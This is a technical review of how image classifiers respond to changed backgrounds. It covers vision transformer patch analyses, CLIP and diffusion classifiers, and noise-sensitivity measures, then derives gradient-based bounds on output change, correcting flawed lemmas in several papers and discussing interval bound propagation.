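When a network misclassifies an object on a mismatched background, it may have failed to detect the object, or it may have detected the object but based its prediction on the background. Vision transformers make it possible to partly test which happened. They divide the image into patches, 196 in the model ViT-B/16, and gather information from all of them into one extra vector that determines the prediction. Bersch and colleagues applied the final classifier to each patch separately to see which class it predicted.

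When the classifier was wrong even though many patches favoured the object's class, that class was among the five highest-scoring classes 98.7% of the time, usually in second place. In errors where few patches favoured the object's class, it was in the top five only 37% of the time. Errors of this second kind, where the object went undetected, account for most of the fall in accuracy with distance.

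In the lost cases, the patches moved further towards the object in the last layer while the summary vector moved away from it. The network seems to have failed to combine the evidence, but part of this pattern follows from how the cases were selected, since a case only counts as lost if the final summary is wrong. A repair by Bersch and colleagues gives better evidence that the network had usable information about the object, though it doesn't show why the network failed to use it. They switched to the second-ranked class when the top two logits were close, the patches for the second class formed a tighter cluster, and the two classes were far apart. This recovered 4,277 lost objects, made 456 correct answers wrong, and raised accuracy by 5.7 points. They chose the thresholds on the same images, so the gain on new images may be smaller, but the same rule also improved four other transformers.

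### CLIP models and diffusion classifiers

CLIP models, which are trained on captions, also lose accuracy when the background changes. The one CLIP model among the 35 declined along the ranking like the others. *Perceptual Grouping in Contrastive Vision-Language Models* reported that CLIP lost 18 points on waterbirds moved to land and 8.6 points on land birds moved to water, from 99.1% to 90.5%.

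The effect of the background is harder to isolate in natural photographs. On CounterAnimal, every CLIP model in *Are We Done with Object-Centric Learning?* was more than 5 points less accurate on the hard group than on the easy group, but part of that gap comes from the animals rather than the backgrounds. To address this, Agarwal and colleagues built COVAR, a set of images that varies visual factors in a controlled way, and used it to compare 18 versions of CLIP.

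A diffusion model generates images by removing noise step by step, guided by text. To classify an image with one, you add noise to the image, have the model predict that noise under each candidate caption, and pick the caption with the smallest error. *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?* (Fathi, Ayar and colleagues, 2026) compared such a classifier with an OpenCLIP model with the same text encoder, using 20 ImageNet classes with altered backgrounds.

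| Background | Diffusion classifier | OpenCLIP |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 91.4% | 97.5% |
| Regenerated from the class name | 97.0% | 99.6% |
| Conflicting colour | 76.8% | 92.0% |
| Conflicting texture | 72.4% | 90.1% |
| Removed | 81.3% | 97.1% |

Conflicting colour and texture reduced the odds of a correct answer about equally for the two models, by factors of 3.2 and 4.1 for the diffusion classifier and 3.4 and 4.3 for OpenCLIP. Fathi and colleagues conclude that the diffusion classifier relies far more on the background, because it lost 15 and 19 points of accuracy against about 2 for OpenCLIP. However, in their own results OpenCLIP lost 5.5 and 7.4 points, and the comparison in points is also affected by the models' different starting accuracies.

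Removing the background lowered the diffusion classifier's accuracy by 10 points and OpenCLIP's by less than half a point. A plausible reason is that the diffusion classifier's score adds up errors over the whole image, so a large background can outweigh a small object. Consistent with this, when the image had a background, the prediction error was larger there than over the object at every noise level. The same trends appeared in Stable Diffusion 3, a newer model with a different design.

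### Adding noise to the object or the background

Another way to avoid pasting is to leave the picture in place and disturb part of it. Moayeri, Pope and colleagues (2022), in *A Comprehensive Study of Image Classification Model Sensitivity*, added random noise either to the object or to the background, at seven strengths, in about 5,000 test images from ten classes. Let a_obj be the accuracy with noise on the object, a_bg the accuracy with noise on the background, and ā their average. They define relative foreground sensitivity as

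RFS = (a_bg − a_obj) / (2 min(ā, 1 − ā))

The denominator is the largest gap possible at that average, so RFS ranges from −1 to 1. A positive value means that noise on the object lowers accuracy more than noise on the background does. If accuracy is 50% with a noisy object and 70% with a noisy background, RFS is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25.

Most models were more sensitive to noise on the object than to noise on the background, but not for every class. For ships, noise on the background often did more harm than noise on the ship. Transformers became relatively more sensitive to the object as the noise grew stronger, while convolutional ResNets stayed about the same.

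Surprisingly, ResNets trained adversarially had the lowest RFS of all groups. In adversarial training, a network learns from images altered slightly to raise its loss, which makes it less responsive to small changes in pixels. A low RFS alone does not prove that these models respond strongly to the background, because RFS is a ratio. A model with accuracies of 80% and 84% has an RFS of only 0.11, but background noise harms it less than it harms the model in the example above. However, when Moayeri and colleagues replaced the backgrounds with grey, the adversarially trained ResNets were among the models that lost the most accuracy, so their stability under small pixel changes did not protect them from a large change of background.

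### Whether more accurate models are more robust

Like Sehwag and colleagues, Xiao and colleagues found that networks with higher ImageNet accuracy did better on backgrounds alone, yet tended to have a smaller accuracy gap between images with same-class backgrounds and images with random ones.

Some of the trend would appear even if a new background affected every network equally. Suppose the margins of two networks each follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1, and a new background lowers every margin by 0.5. A network with 80% accuracy falls to 63%, and one with 95% falls to 87%. The more accurate network loses 8 points instead of 17 because fewer of its images were close to the decision boundary.

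Benchmark accuracy is also a poor guide to how sensitive an individual model is to the background. The two ResNet-50s in ImageNet-9 were equally accurate on unedited photographs, but their gaps were 6 and 14 points. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 had a smaller gap than two other ImageNet-trained networks that were more accurate on ImageNet. All the models in the noise tests exceeded 90% accuracy, but their relative sensitivities differed widely with the training method. Someone choosing a model for new surroundings would do better to test it on changed backgrounds than to rely on its benchmark score.

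Accuracy also depends on what replaces the original background. On VOC12 photographs, Sehwag and colleagues measured a fall in accuracy from 95% to 75% with white backgrounds and to 46% with textured ones. Removing the original background explains at most part of the drop to 46%, so the texture itself must have pushed many predictions towards other classes. A single figure for "robustness to background changes" therefore depends heavily on which backgrounds the experimenter picked.

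### Changing the training images

When a composite changes a network's prediction, the cause must be the new background or the join around the pasted object. Same-class controls and edge measurements make it unlikely that the join explains the whole effect. These results identify the cause within the test image, but they don't show how much each factor contributed to the 22 points lost at new camera traps, or that a link between backgrounds and labels in the training set made the network sensitive to backgrounds. Testing the effect of that link requires changing the training set and keeping everything else the same.

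In *Measuring the Effect of Background on Classification and Feature Importance*, Sielemann, Barner and colleagues (2025) used computer-generated images of 82 German traffic signs. One kind of training set showed signs in their usual surroundings, such as a wildlife warning in the countryside or a warning about children in a town. The other kind used random surroundings. Each kind had three versions, which differed in how much the camera angle varied. The team trained three networks on each set and used heat maps to measure the share of positive weight that fell on the sign.

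Training on linked surroundings slightly reduced the share of the heat map on the sign, as expected. With frontal views, this share was 0.633 for a ConvNeXt-Small network trained on linked surroundings and 0.659 for one trained on random surroundings, as measured by Kernel SHAP, which hides parts of the image and records how the output changes. Grad-CAM showed the same tendency in most comparisons but the opposite in two of nine.

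The task had a larger effect. When Sielemann and colleagues trained networks on signs of only one shape, the share of weight on the sign rose by 0.03 to 0.08. This is probably because distinguishing round signs from triangular ones requires using the edge between sign and background, which matters less when all the signs have the same shape. Weight just outside the sign may therefore come from using the sign's outline, which is a valid cue.

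On the same test images, the accuracy of networks trained on linked and on random surroundings differed by less than 0.1 percentage points, and nearly all results were above 99%. Networks trained on linked surroundings were slightly but consistently more accurate when the test images had the same link. More heat-map weight on the background was therefore not a sign of a bad classifier in this experiment. Traffic signs are designed to be easy to read, so the background adds little information, as in the two-feature example with a clear object. Sielemann and colleagues propose adding fog, rain or heavy occlusion to the test images to make the signs less clear and bring out larger differences.

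## From background gradients to a bound on the change in output

Pasting objects onto new backgrounds tests a network only on the backgrounds someone tried, and in ImageNet-9 a few backgrounds did far more harm than the rest. A bound can also cover untried backgrounds, because it depends only on how much the background changes and how steeply the output responds along the way. The derivation starts with two images that share their object pixels.

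### The straight path between two images

Call the source image x_S and the target image x_T, and let d = x_T − x_S. Because the object pixels are the same, d is zero on all of them. The straight path between the images consists of the blends

x(t) = x_S + t d, with t running from 0 to 1

Along this path, the old background fades into the new one while the object stays unchanged. At t = 0.5, each background pixel is the average of its old and new values.

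Let f be one output of the network, such as the logit for "cow". By the chain rule, f(x(t)) changes with t at the rate ∇f(x(t)) · d, where the dot means multiplying entry by entry and adding up. Integrating this rate over the path gives the total change:

f(x_T) − f(x_S) = ∫₀¹ ∇f(x(t)) · d dt

The zeros in d cancel the object part of the gradient, so only the background gradient g(t) = (1 − M) ⊙ ∇f(x(t)) contributes. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, g(t) · d is at most the L2 norm of g(t) times the L2 norm of d. If G is the largest L2 norm of the background gradient on the path, then

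|f(x_T) − f(x_S)| ≤ G ‖d‖₂

For example, in the two-pixel function f(x) = 3x₁ + 4x₂², x₁ is the object and x₂ is the background. Between the images (0.6, 0.5) and (0.6, 1.0), the background gradient rises steadily from 4 to 8. Its average is 6, so the output changes by 6 × 0.5 = 3. The bound uses the largest gradient and gives 8 × 0.5 = 4. The object's slope doesn't affect either result because x₁ stays at 0.6.

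The same integral underlies integrated gradients, a popular method for explaining predictions introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017). The method splits the integral into one term per pixel, so the terms add up to the total change in output. For paired images, every object pixel's term is zero, and the background terms show which parts of the background changed the prediction.

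The bound is useful because one number can cover many backgrounds. Let G be the largest background gradient over all images that differ from x_S only in the background and by at most a distance r. The output then changes by at most G r for any of these backgrounds, because the straight path from x_S to each image stays inside the set, and blends of valid images are also valid, with pixel values between 0 and 1. The bound is of little use for a single pair of available images, since running the network on both gives the exact change.

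### Other ways to measure the change

The argument also works with other norms. Jordan and Dimakis define the dual of a norm as

‖z‖* = the largest value of y · z over all y with ‖y‖ ≤ 1

Setting y = d/‖d‖ shows that g · d is at most ‖g‖* ‖d‖. The general bound is therefore

|f(x_T) − f(x_S)| ≤ G* ‖d‖

where G* is the largest dual norm of the background gradient on the path. This gives the same pairings as before, L2 with L2 and L1 with the maximum norm.

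All of these bounds hold at once, so one can use the smallest. Suppose that each of 90,000 background values moves up or down by c, and that the output responds to only one of them, with slope 1. The L2 norm of the change is c√90,000 = 300c and that of the gradient is 1, so the L2 bound is 300c. Multiplying the maximum norm of the change by the L1 norm of the gradient gives a bound of c, which is the exact size of the output change. This bound is never larger than the L2 bound when all values move by the same amount. If only one value moves, the smallest bound is the L1 norm of the change times the maximum norm of the gradient.

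### Why kinks do not break the argument

The integral requires a gradient along the path, and a ReLU network has no gradient at its kinks. Isolated kinks do not affect the bound, because the network's output along a straight path is continuous and consists of finitely many linear pieces. The bound applies to each piece, and summing over the pieces gives the bound for the whole path.

Lerma and Lucas (2021) point out in *Symmetry-Preserving Paths in Integrated Gradients* that the argument needs more than a continuous function with a gradient almost everywhere, meaning everywhere except on a set of total size zero. Less careful versions assume only these two properties. Cantor's staircase has both, but it climbs from 0 to 1 with zero slope almost everywhere, so a bound based on its slope would wrongly be zero. ReLU networks avoid this problem because, unlike the staircase, they have a finite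 Lipschitz constant.

A path can also run along a kink. The function max(a, b) has a kink wherever a = b, so it has no gradient at any point on the straight line from (0, 0) to (1, 1). Something similar can happen with images if both contain the same black patch, and a neuron receives input only from that patch and has no constant term. The input to the neuron's ReLU then stays at the kink along the whole path. Lerma and Lucas exclude such paths by assumption.

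In *Conservative set valued fields, automatic differentiation, stochastic gradient methods and deep learning*, Bolte and Pauwels (2019) show that the exclusion is unnecessary. They replace the missing gradient at a kink with a set of candidates, which includes the gradients of the adjoining pieces. For max(a, b) on the diagonal, these are (1, 0) and (0, 1), and both give the correct slope of 1 in the direction (1, 1). They prove that, for a broad class of functions that includes ReLU networks, all the candidates give the correct slope along any path at almost every point. The integral and the bound therefore hold with any of the candidates. The result also covers the gradients computed by backpropagation, the standard algorithm.

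Backpropagation can still return the wrong gradient at a single point. Jordan and Dimakis give the example 2x − ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x), which equals x and has slope 1 everywhere, though PyTorch returns 2 at x = 0. An error at one point does not change the integral, but it can inflate a maximum that includes the point. Jordan and Dimakis prove that almost every choice of weights avoids such errors. *LipBaB* (2021) adds that a search for the largest gradient in a region can skip the kinks. The candidate gradients at a kink are averages of nearby gradients, or limits of them, and an average cannot have a larger norm than the largest gradient in it.

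### A linear model reaches the bound

No formula that uses only G and the distance can give a smaller bound. In a linear model with weights 3 and 4 on two background pixels, the background gradient is (3, 4) everywhere, so G = 5. The change (0.3, 0.4) from the earlier example has length 0.5 and raises the output by 2.5, which equals the bound. A linear model reaches the bound whenever the background change is a multiple of the background weights.

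The change (0.4, −0.3) also has length 0.5, but the output stays the same because 1.2 − 1.2 = 0. The bound covers the worst direction, and with many pixels most directions are far from the worst. For a randomly chosen direction among 90,000 values, the typical change in a linear model is about 1/300 of the bound. Real background changes are not random, though. If a classifier has learned to use grass, replacing the grass with sand moves the image in a direction its output is sensitive to. The actual change will usually fall between the random case and the bound.

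### Numbers for a full-sized photograph

If the background takes up 60% of a 224 by 224 colour image, about 90,317 of its 150,528 values can change. Suppose the root-mean-square change is 0.25 on a scale from 0 to 1. This is what one would expect from two unrelated backgrounds with the same average brightness and a standard deviation of about 0.18 in their pixel values. The L2 distance is then

0.25 × √90,317 ≈ 75

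To guarantee that a logit changes by less than 2, G must therefore be below 2/75, or about 0.027.

The gradient and the distance must use the same pixel scale. Many networks first divide pixel values by about 0.225, after which the distance is about 334 and the limit on G is about 0.006.

Ordinary networks are probably far from meeting this limit. Weng, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, used an attack algorithm to search for the smallest pixel changes that would make ImageNet networks choose the runner-up class. For a ResNet-50, an average L2 change of 0.212 was enough, about 1/350 of the distance in the example. If a lead of 2 between two logits vanishes over a distance of 0.212, the gradient of that lead must have a norm of at least 2/0.212, or 9.4, somewhere along the path.

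This figure does not measure G, because the attack also changed object pixels and followed a different path. But even a background gradient with 1% of that norm would be more than three times too large. The network also wasn't trained against such attacks, and that training can make gradients much smaller. Finding G requires searching along the path or over a whole set of backgrounds, which is a separate problem.

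When G is too large, the bound can't guarantee that the prediction will stay the same, but it still may. The ImageNet-trained ResNet-50 in the ImageNet-9 tests classified 76% of objects correctly on random backgrounds. A network's output can change sharply in response to a carefully chosen pattern of pixel changes but only mildly in response to most real backgrounds.

Smaller images allow a larger G. For a grey image of 28 by 28 pixels, with the same share of background and the same average change, the distance is 5.4 and G can be as high as 0.37. This does not by itself make small images safer. If someone enlarges an image by copying each pixel into a block of four, and the network begins by averaging each block, the distance doubles but the gradient norm halves. The bound stays the same because the network receives the same information.

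### When the label is certain to stay the same

A logit can change without changing the prediction, so a guarantee for the label has to compare classes. Let c be the class that the network predicts for x_S, and let j be a rival class. The difference z_c − z_j is positive at x_S, and the path argument applies to it as to any other output. If G_j is the largest background gradient of this difference on the path, the difference can fall by at most G_j ‖d‖. The network therefore keeps its label if, for every rival j,

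z_c(x_S) − z_j(x_S) > G_j ‖d‖

This example again uses the picture with logits of 3 for "cow", 1 for "horse" and 0 for "dog", and a new background at a distance of 75. The sensitivities are invented for illustration.

| Rival | Logit difference | Sensitivity of the difference | Largest possible fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Horse | 2 | 0.020 | 1.5 |
| Dog | 3 | 0.035 | 2.6 |

Neither rival can overtake "cow", so the label stays the same. A cruder test that compares the margin of 2 with the larger sensitivity multiplied by 75 would not establish this, because 0.035 × 75 is about 2.6. A class other than the closest rival can also be the one that changes the label. If the sensitivity for "dog" were 0.05, the possible fall in the margin over "dog" would be 3.75, and only "dog" could overtake "cow".

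This condition adapts a theorem for small changes to any pixels from *Formal Guarantees on the Robustness of a Classifier against Adversarial Manipulation* (Hein and Andriushchenko, 2017). Hein and Andriushchenko integrate along the same straight path, then replace the gradient on the path with its largest value in a ball of radius R around the image. The guaranteed distance is the smaller of R and the smallest ratio of logit difference to that largest gradient. A larger ball allows larger changes but may contain steeper gradients, so they choose the R that gives the largest guaranteed distance. For new backgrounds, the ball needs to include only changes to background pixels, and only the background gradient matters.

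The inequality above is strict because the theorem allows the change to equal the guaranteed distance, where two classes can tie. The theorem assumes outputs without kinks, but Weng and colleagues extended it to ReLU networks by using the slope in each direction instead of the gradient.

Bounding the sensitivity of each logit separately also gives a valid guarantee, because the gradient norm of a difference is never larger than the sum of the two logits' gradient norms, as Hein and Andriushchenko note. But this guarantee can be much weaker. Suppose a brighter background raises every logit equally, each with a gradient norm of 1. The sum for two logits is 2, even though the differences between logits, and hence the probabilities and the label, do not change. In the numerical example, separate bounds guarantee that a lead of 2 survives only if neither logit can change by more than 1, which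 halves the allowed G to about 0.013.

The guarantee is that the network's prediction stays the same, whether right or wrong. If the network classifies a camel on grass as a cow, a small enough sensitivity ensures that it makes the same mistake on sand.

### A comparison of two models without a proof

Hong and colleagues use background gradients to explain why their training method, ALIGN, should help on new domains. In their Lemma 1, they compare a model f₁ that is sensitive to all features with a model f₂ whose background gradient is close to zero. They state that if two images have the same object and different backgrounds, the output of f₂ changes strictly less:

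|f₂(x_T) − f₂(x_S)| < |f₁(x_T) − f₁(x_S)|

They add a second inequality for the ratio of output change to distance, but it is the first inequality with both sides divided by that distance. They prove the paper's three other lemmas in the appendix but omit a proof of this one. As stated, the lemma is false for two reasons.

The background gradient can be small at two images but large along the path between them. Suppose the images differ only in a single background value b, which rises from 0 to 1, and let f₂ = 2(3b² − 2b³). The slope is 12b(1 − b), which is zero at both images but reaches 3 halfway between them, and the output rises by 2. A model f₁ equal to the object value plus b/2 has a slope of 0.5 everywhere, including at both images, yet its output rises by only 0.5.

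The lemma can also fail when the gradient of f₂ is tiny everywhere, because the effects of different background changes on f₁ may cancel. Let f₁ be the object value plus 4b₁ − 4b₂, where b₁ and b₂ are two background values. If both rise by 0.3, the output of f₁ stays the same. If f₂ is the object value plus 0.01b₁, its output changes by 0.003, more than that of f₁. The strict inequality fails even if f₂ ignores the background, because then neither output changes.

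A correct version needs a condition on each model. If G₂ is the background sensitivity of f₂ on the path, the output of f₂ changes by at most G₂‖d‖. The comparison holds whenever the output of f₁ changes by more than that, for example if it rises by more than G₂ per unit of distance along the whole path. The lemma then describes what is likely when a model relies heavily on the background and the change affects this reliance.

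The larger the distance, the closer to zero the gradient must be for the bound to be informative. Hong and colleagues' outputs are probabilities, which can never change by more than 1. At a distance of 75, the bound adds information only if G₂ is below 1/75, or about 0.013.

### A true bound with a faulty proof

Ghitu, Wicker and Piratla (2025), in *Model Guidance via Robust Feature Attribution*, do give a proof for their bound. It supports R4, a training method that penalises the largest background gradient in a neighbourhood of each training image. Suppose the background gradient has a norm of at most δ at every image that differs from x′ only in the background and by at most ε. For any such image x, they state that

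|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δε(1 + ε/2)

Their proof approximates f near x′ by a straight line and bounds the error. The straight line contributes at most δε to the change in output. By Taylor's theorem, the error is at most Mε²/2, where M is the largest norm of the Hessian. The Hessian is the table of second derivatives, which measures how fast the gradient changes. Their general formula for the error leaves out the power on the distance, but their result includes it. They state that a gradient of at most δ "trivially" limits the Hessian to δ as well. Substituting δ for M and adding the two terms gives the bound, δε + δε²/2.

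The step from gradient to Hessian is wrong, because a gentle slope can change direction quickly. Consider the function of one variable

f(x) = (δ/k) sin(kx)

A limit on a function's slope does not imply a limit on its second derivative. For example, the function (δ/k) sin(kx) has slope δ cos(kx), which never exceeds δ in size, but its second derivative, −δk sin(kx), reaches δk, and k can be arbitrarily large. With δ = 0.1 and k = 100, the slope stays within 0.1 while the second derivative reaches 10. The ReLU networks that Ghitu and colleagues train raise a further problem because they have no second derivative at their kinks, so Taylor's theorem does not apply across those points.

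For smooth networks, a separate bound on the Hessian repairs the Taylor argument. If the Hessian's norm is at most H, the output changes by at most ‖g‖ε + Hε²/2, where g is the background gradient at x′. In the two-pixel example, this gives 4 × 0.5 + 8 × 0.5²/2 = 3, the exact change. This version needs the gradient at only one image, but bounding the Hessian of a large network is hard.

The bound of Ghitu and colleagues is nevertheless true, and the path argument proves it without any second derivatives. The straight path from x′ to x stays in the neighbourhood where the background gradient is at most δ, so

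|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δε

The path argument's bound, δε, is smaller than the published bound, δε(1 + ε/2), and also holds for ReLU networks. The difference is large for realistic backgrounds. With δ = 0.02 and ε = 75, the path argument limits the change to 1.5, so a lead of 2 is guaranteed to survive. The published bound is 38.5 times larger, about 58, which is too large to guarantee that any lead of practical size survives.

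The extra factor also depends on the units. If pixel values run from 0 to 255 instead of 0 to 1, ε becomes 255 times as large and δ 255 times as small. Their product is still 1.5, but the factor 1 + ε/2 rises to about 9,560. The published bound then exceeds 14,000 for the same network and two photographs.

Ghitu and colleagues use the extra term to argue that R4 is better than IBP-Ex, an earlier method that limits how much the output changes when the background does. They say IBP-Ex controls the δε part but leaves δε²/2 largely uncontrolled. But the change in output already includes effects of every order, so a method that limits it throughout the neighbourhood leaves no second-order part to control separately.

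They also compare the two methods on a linear model with k background weights. They show that if IBP-Ex limits the output change to τ, each weight is at most τ/ε, and conclude that the norm of the k weights is at most √k τ/ε. Their corresponding bound for R4 has no factor √k, which they present as an advantage. The factor is unnecessary for IBP-Ex too, because moving the background by ε in the direction of the weights changes the output by ε times their norm, so the norm is at most τ/ε. For a linear model, limiting the output change to τ and limiting the background gradient to τ/ε are therefore the same constraint. Any advantage of R4 must come from how well each method enforces its limit in nonlinear networks.

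## Finding the largest background gradient, not just the one at the training image

Backpropagation returns the background gradient at one image, but the bound uses the largest background gradient anywhere on the straight path between the two backgrounds. These can differ by a factor of several thousand. Suppose an output contains the term 3 tanh(5b), where b is a background value between −1 and 1, and tanh is a smooth step from −1 to 1. The slope of this term is 15/cosh²(5b), which is 15 at b = 0 but only about 0.003 at b = 1. Extrapolating from the slope at b = 1 gives a change of less than 0.01 when b moves to −1, but the output actually changes by about 6.

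The slope is just as small at b = −1, but it reaches 15 at b = 0. With G = 15 and a distance of 2, the bound is 30, which is valid but five times the true change.

Dividing the path into pieces and adding up a bound for each gives a tighter bound. Four equal pieces give 15.4, eight give 9.8, and finer divisions approach 6. But this requires finding the largest slope on each piece, so a tighter bound takes more computation.

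### Zero gradients at the training points

A gradient penalty applies only to background gradients at the training images, so a network can satisfy it and still contain a step like the one above. Heo, Piratla and colleagues (2023), in *Use Perturbations when Learning from Explanations*, analysed when small gradients at the training points are enough. They studied a Gaussian process rather than a network. A Gaussian process fits a function to data by adding up smooth bumps, and the width of the bumps, called the length scale θ, determines how smooth the function is.

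Their inputs have an object coordinate x₁ and a background coordinate x₂, and the fitted function must have zero slope in x₂ at every training point. The length scales are random, and 1/θ² has the average α/β, so a small α/β means smooth functions. Their Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on the change in output when x₂ rises by δ:

f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂) ≥ 2δ(α/β) × (a term of order x₁²x₂⁶ + δx₁²x₂⁵)

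Heo and colleagues conclude that zero gradients at the training points protect against background changes elsewhere only if the whole function is very smooth. The theorem does not establish this, because a small lower limit on the change still allows a large change. Smoothness therefore does not guarantee this protection here.

The proof also has gaps. It uses an approximation that requires δ to be much smaller than the distance to every training point. It multiplies inequalities by coefficients that may be negative, and a negative coefficient would reverse the inequality. It also averages over the length scales as if the coefficients did not depend on them. The formula cannot hold everywhere, because the fitted function returns to zero far from the data, so its changes cannot keep growing like x₂⁶.

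If the background slope is zero at a training point and the second derivative in the background direction never exceeds H in magnitude, the output changes by at most Hr²/2 within a distance r in that direction. A bump of height 1 and width θ has a second derivative of at most 1/θ², so wide bumps keep H small. A function that is level at b = −1 and b = 1 but rises by 6 between them must have a second derivative of at least 6 somewhere, so smoothing that keeps H below 6 rules out such a step. The usual way to smooth a neural network, however, is to penalise all its weights, which also weakens its response to the object.

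Heo and colleagues illustrated this with a three-layer network and coloured points in a plane. The network had to predict the colour from the horizontal coordinate and ignore the vertical one, so the ideal boundary was vertical. With a gradient penalty alone, the boundary was nearly vertical at every training point but curved in between. Adding a strong penalty on the weights straightened it. IBP-Ex, their method of training on guaranteed output ranges, produced nearly vertical boundaries without a weight penalty. The evidence is a set of pictures from a single toy dataset, but it shows the same failure as the tanh example in a network trained by gradient descent.

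### How much of the input space training covers

IBP-Ex trains on whole ranges of background values, so its success depends on how much of the input space those ranges reach. Heo and colleagues call an input covered if the loss there is below a small threshold. They define the coverage gap C as the largest distance, measured along x₂, from any input to the nearest covered one. Their Theorem 2 states that

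|f(x₁, x₂ + δ) − f(x₁, x₂)| ≤ 2C(α/β) δ_max f_max

In the proof, δ_max is the largest distance along x₂ from any input to its nearest training point, and f_max is the largest output. According to this formula, better coverage reduces the effect of the background even if the function is no smoother.

The proof relies on an incorrect bound on the slope, δ_max f_max/θ². The slope of a Gaussian process depends on the distances to all training points, not just the nearest, and contributions with opposite signs can cancel in the output but add up in the slope. For example, suppose the length scale is 1 and there are two training points, at b = −1 and b = 1, with targets −1 and 1. For inputs between them, δ_max and f_max are both 1, so the bound is 1, but the slope at b = 0 is 1.40.

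Another problem is that the definition of C measures distance only along x₂, so the nearest covered input may show a different object. The proof also treats the output as identical at all covered inputs with the same object, although a low loss only makes it similar.

These gaps can be closed by changing the assumptions. Suppose that every image has a covered image with the same object within a background distance C, and that the output at each covered image is within τ of a target that depends only on the object. If G is the largest background gradient on the short paths to the covered images, then for any two images with the same object

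|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ 2GC + 2τ

The output changes by at most GC between each image and its covered neighbour, and the outputs at the two neighbours differ by at most 2τ. The total change is therefore at most 2GC + 2τ, which can be small even when G is large, if C is small enough. With G = 15, C = 0.1 and τ = 0.1, the change is at most 3.2, however far apart the two backgrounds are.

A small C is hard to achieve for full-sized photographs. Suppose training covers every change of up to 0.1 in each background value around an image. In the earlier example, where swapping the background moves the image an L2 distance of about 75, the new image is still at least 45 from the covered region. Other training images help only if they show the same object.

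Extending the smoothness argument to deep networks is also difficult, because they have no length scale to set. In an appendix, Heo and colleagues consider networks with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons and zero background gradients at the training images. They state that the change in output is on the order of the squared weights times the distance. This is correct as an upper bound, but it holds for any network with one hidden layer of ReLU neurons, whether or not the background gradients are zero. It is not a lower bound, because a network whose background weights are all zero does not respond to the background, however large its object weights are.

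Kinks are the main reason the gradient at one image applies to so few others. *Towards Robust Explanations for Deep Neural Networks* (2020) shows that the gradient of a ReLU network changes only at kinks, and bounds its total change between two images by a quantity that grows with the weights and the number of kinks crossed. A zero gradient therefore guarantees a constant output only as far as the nearest kink.

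### Searching for steep points

The simplest way to estimate G is to compute the gradient at many backgrounds and keep the largest norm. The true maximum is at least as large as this estimate. A high estimate can therefore disprove a claim that G is small, but a low one may only mean that the steepest image is not in the sample.

In the tanh example, the slope exceeds half its maximum on 17.6% of the range, and ten random samples have a 14% chance of all missing that part. Sampling becomes far less reliable with more pixels. If the output is steep only when ten background values each fall in a window of that relative size, a random image has about a 3 in 100 million chance of meeting the condition, and a million samples will probably all miss.

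Independent random changes also cover only a narrow range of backgrounds. If 90,317 values each change by a random amount between −0.5 and 0.5, the average change has a standard deviation of about 0.001. Such samples practically never brighten the whole background the way replacing grass with snow does. CLEVER, a method by Weng and colleagues, extrapolates from sampled gradient norms to a likely maximum. According to *Lipschitz Continuity in Deep Learning*, this gives a tighter estimate but no mathematical guarantee.

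A search can make better use of the samples by moving towards images with larger background gradients. In the tanh example, a search that starts at b = 1 and takes steps of 0.1 in whichever direction increases the slope reaches the maximum slope of 15 after ten steps. But a search can also stop at a local maximum and miss a higher one.

Ghitu and colleagues use both approaches in their training method R4. One version takes the worst of several random backgrounds. Another repeatedly changes the background to make its gradient differ more from the gradient at the training image, and after each step it moves any pixel value outside the permitted range back into it.

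This search, as Ghitu and colleagues formulate it, has two weaknesses. First, it starts at the training image, where the difference is zero and no direction for increasing it is defined, so it needs a random first step. Second, the gradient of a ReLU network's logit is constant within each linear piece, so a small step almost never changes the gradient and the search has no direction to follow. Using the probability or the loss avoids the second problem because both are curved, but they also flatten out when the network is confident.

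### Guaranteed ranges for the output

Interval bound propagation gives an upper bound on G. It replaces each pixel with a range of values and passes these ranges through the network. To add two ranges, it adds their lower ends to get the new lower end and their upper ends to get the new upper end. Multiplying by a negative weight swaps the ends, and ReLU replaces negative ends with zero. The resulting range contains every output the network can produce for the permitted images, and usually many that it cannot.

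The function relu(b) − relu(b) illustrates the excess. Its output and gradient are always 0. If b lies in [−1, 1], each relu(b) lies in [0, 1], and subtracting one range from the other gives [0 − 1, 1 − 0] = [−1, 1]. The slope of each relu(b) is 0 or 1, so the range for the gradient is also [−1, 1]. The method ignores that both terms depend on the same b, so it allows one to be 1 while the other is 0.

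Such errors multiply from layer to layer. Suppose a layer turns two values into their sum and their difference, each divided by √2, and the next layer does the same. The second layer restores the original values, but each layer widens the ranges by a factor of √2, so they end up twice as wide as they should be. With 512 values, the same construction makes the ranges 512 times too wide.

Splitting the range at b = 0 tightens the gradient's range more than the output's. Between −1 and 0, both terms are zero. Between 0 and 1, each slope is exactly 1, so the gradient's range shrinks to 1 − 1 = 0. The output's range there is still [−1, 1], because each relu(b) can be anything from 0 to 1. Because the gradient is 0 on both halves, the path argument shows that the output cannot change.

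Replacing the fixed ends of each range with straight lines that depend on b also tightens the bounds. On [−1, 1], relu(b) lies between the lines b/2 and (b + 1)/2. These lines are ½ apart, so the output range shrinks to [−½, ½] without splitting. With splitting, it becomes exactly 0, since relu(b) = b on the right half.

The program α,β-CROWN combines such lines with repeated splitting. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) ranks it first among the 13 tools listed. In the worst case, the number of splits doubles with every neuron whose input can be either positive or negative, so splitting alone is infeasible for large networks and wide ranges.

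### Guaranteed ranges for the gradient

The certified version of R4 bounds the gradient with intervals, using a method from *Robust Explanation Constraints for Neural Networks* (Wicker, Heo and colleagues, 2022). Each background value can vary by up to ε while the object pixels stay fixed. A forward pass finds the resulting range of each neuron's input. The slope of the neuron's ReLU is 1 if this range is entirely positive, 0 if it is entirely negative, and otherwise anything in [0, 1]. A backward pass then multiplies these slopes by the weights, as backpropagation does, but with ranges instead of single numbers. Together, the two passes take at most four times as much computation as ordinary ones.

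Consider the small network

f(b) = 3 relu(2b + 1) − relu(b − 0.5)

with the training image at b = 0 and b allowed to rise to 1. The input to the first ReLU lies in [1, 3], so its slope is 1 and it contributes 3 × 2 = 6 to the gradient. The input to the other lies in [−0.5, 0.5], so its slope lies in [0, 1] and it contributes between −1 and 0. The gradient must therefore lie in [5, 6]. This range happens to be exact, because the true slope is 6 below b = 0.5 and 5 above it.

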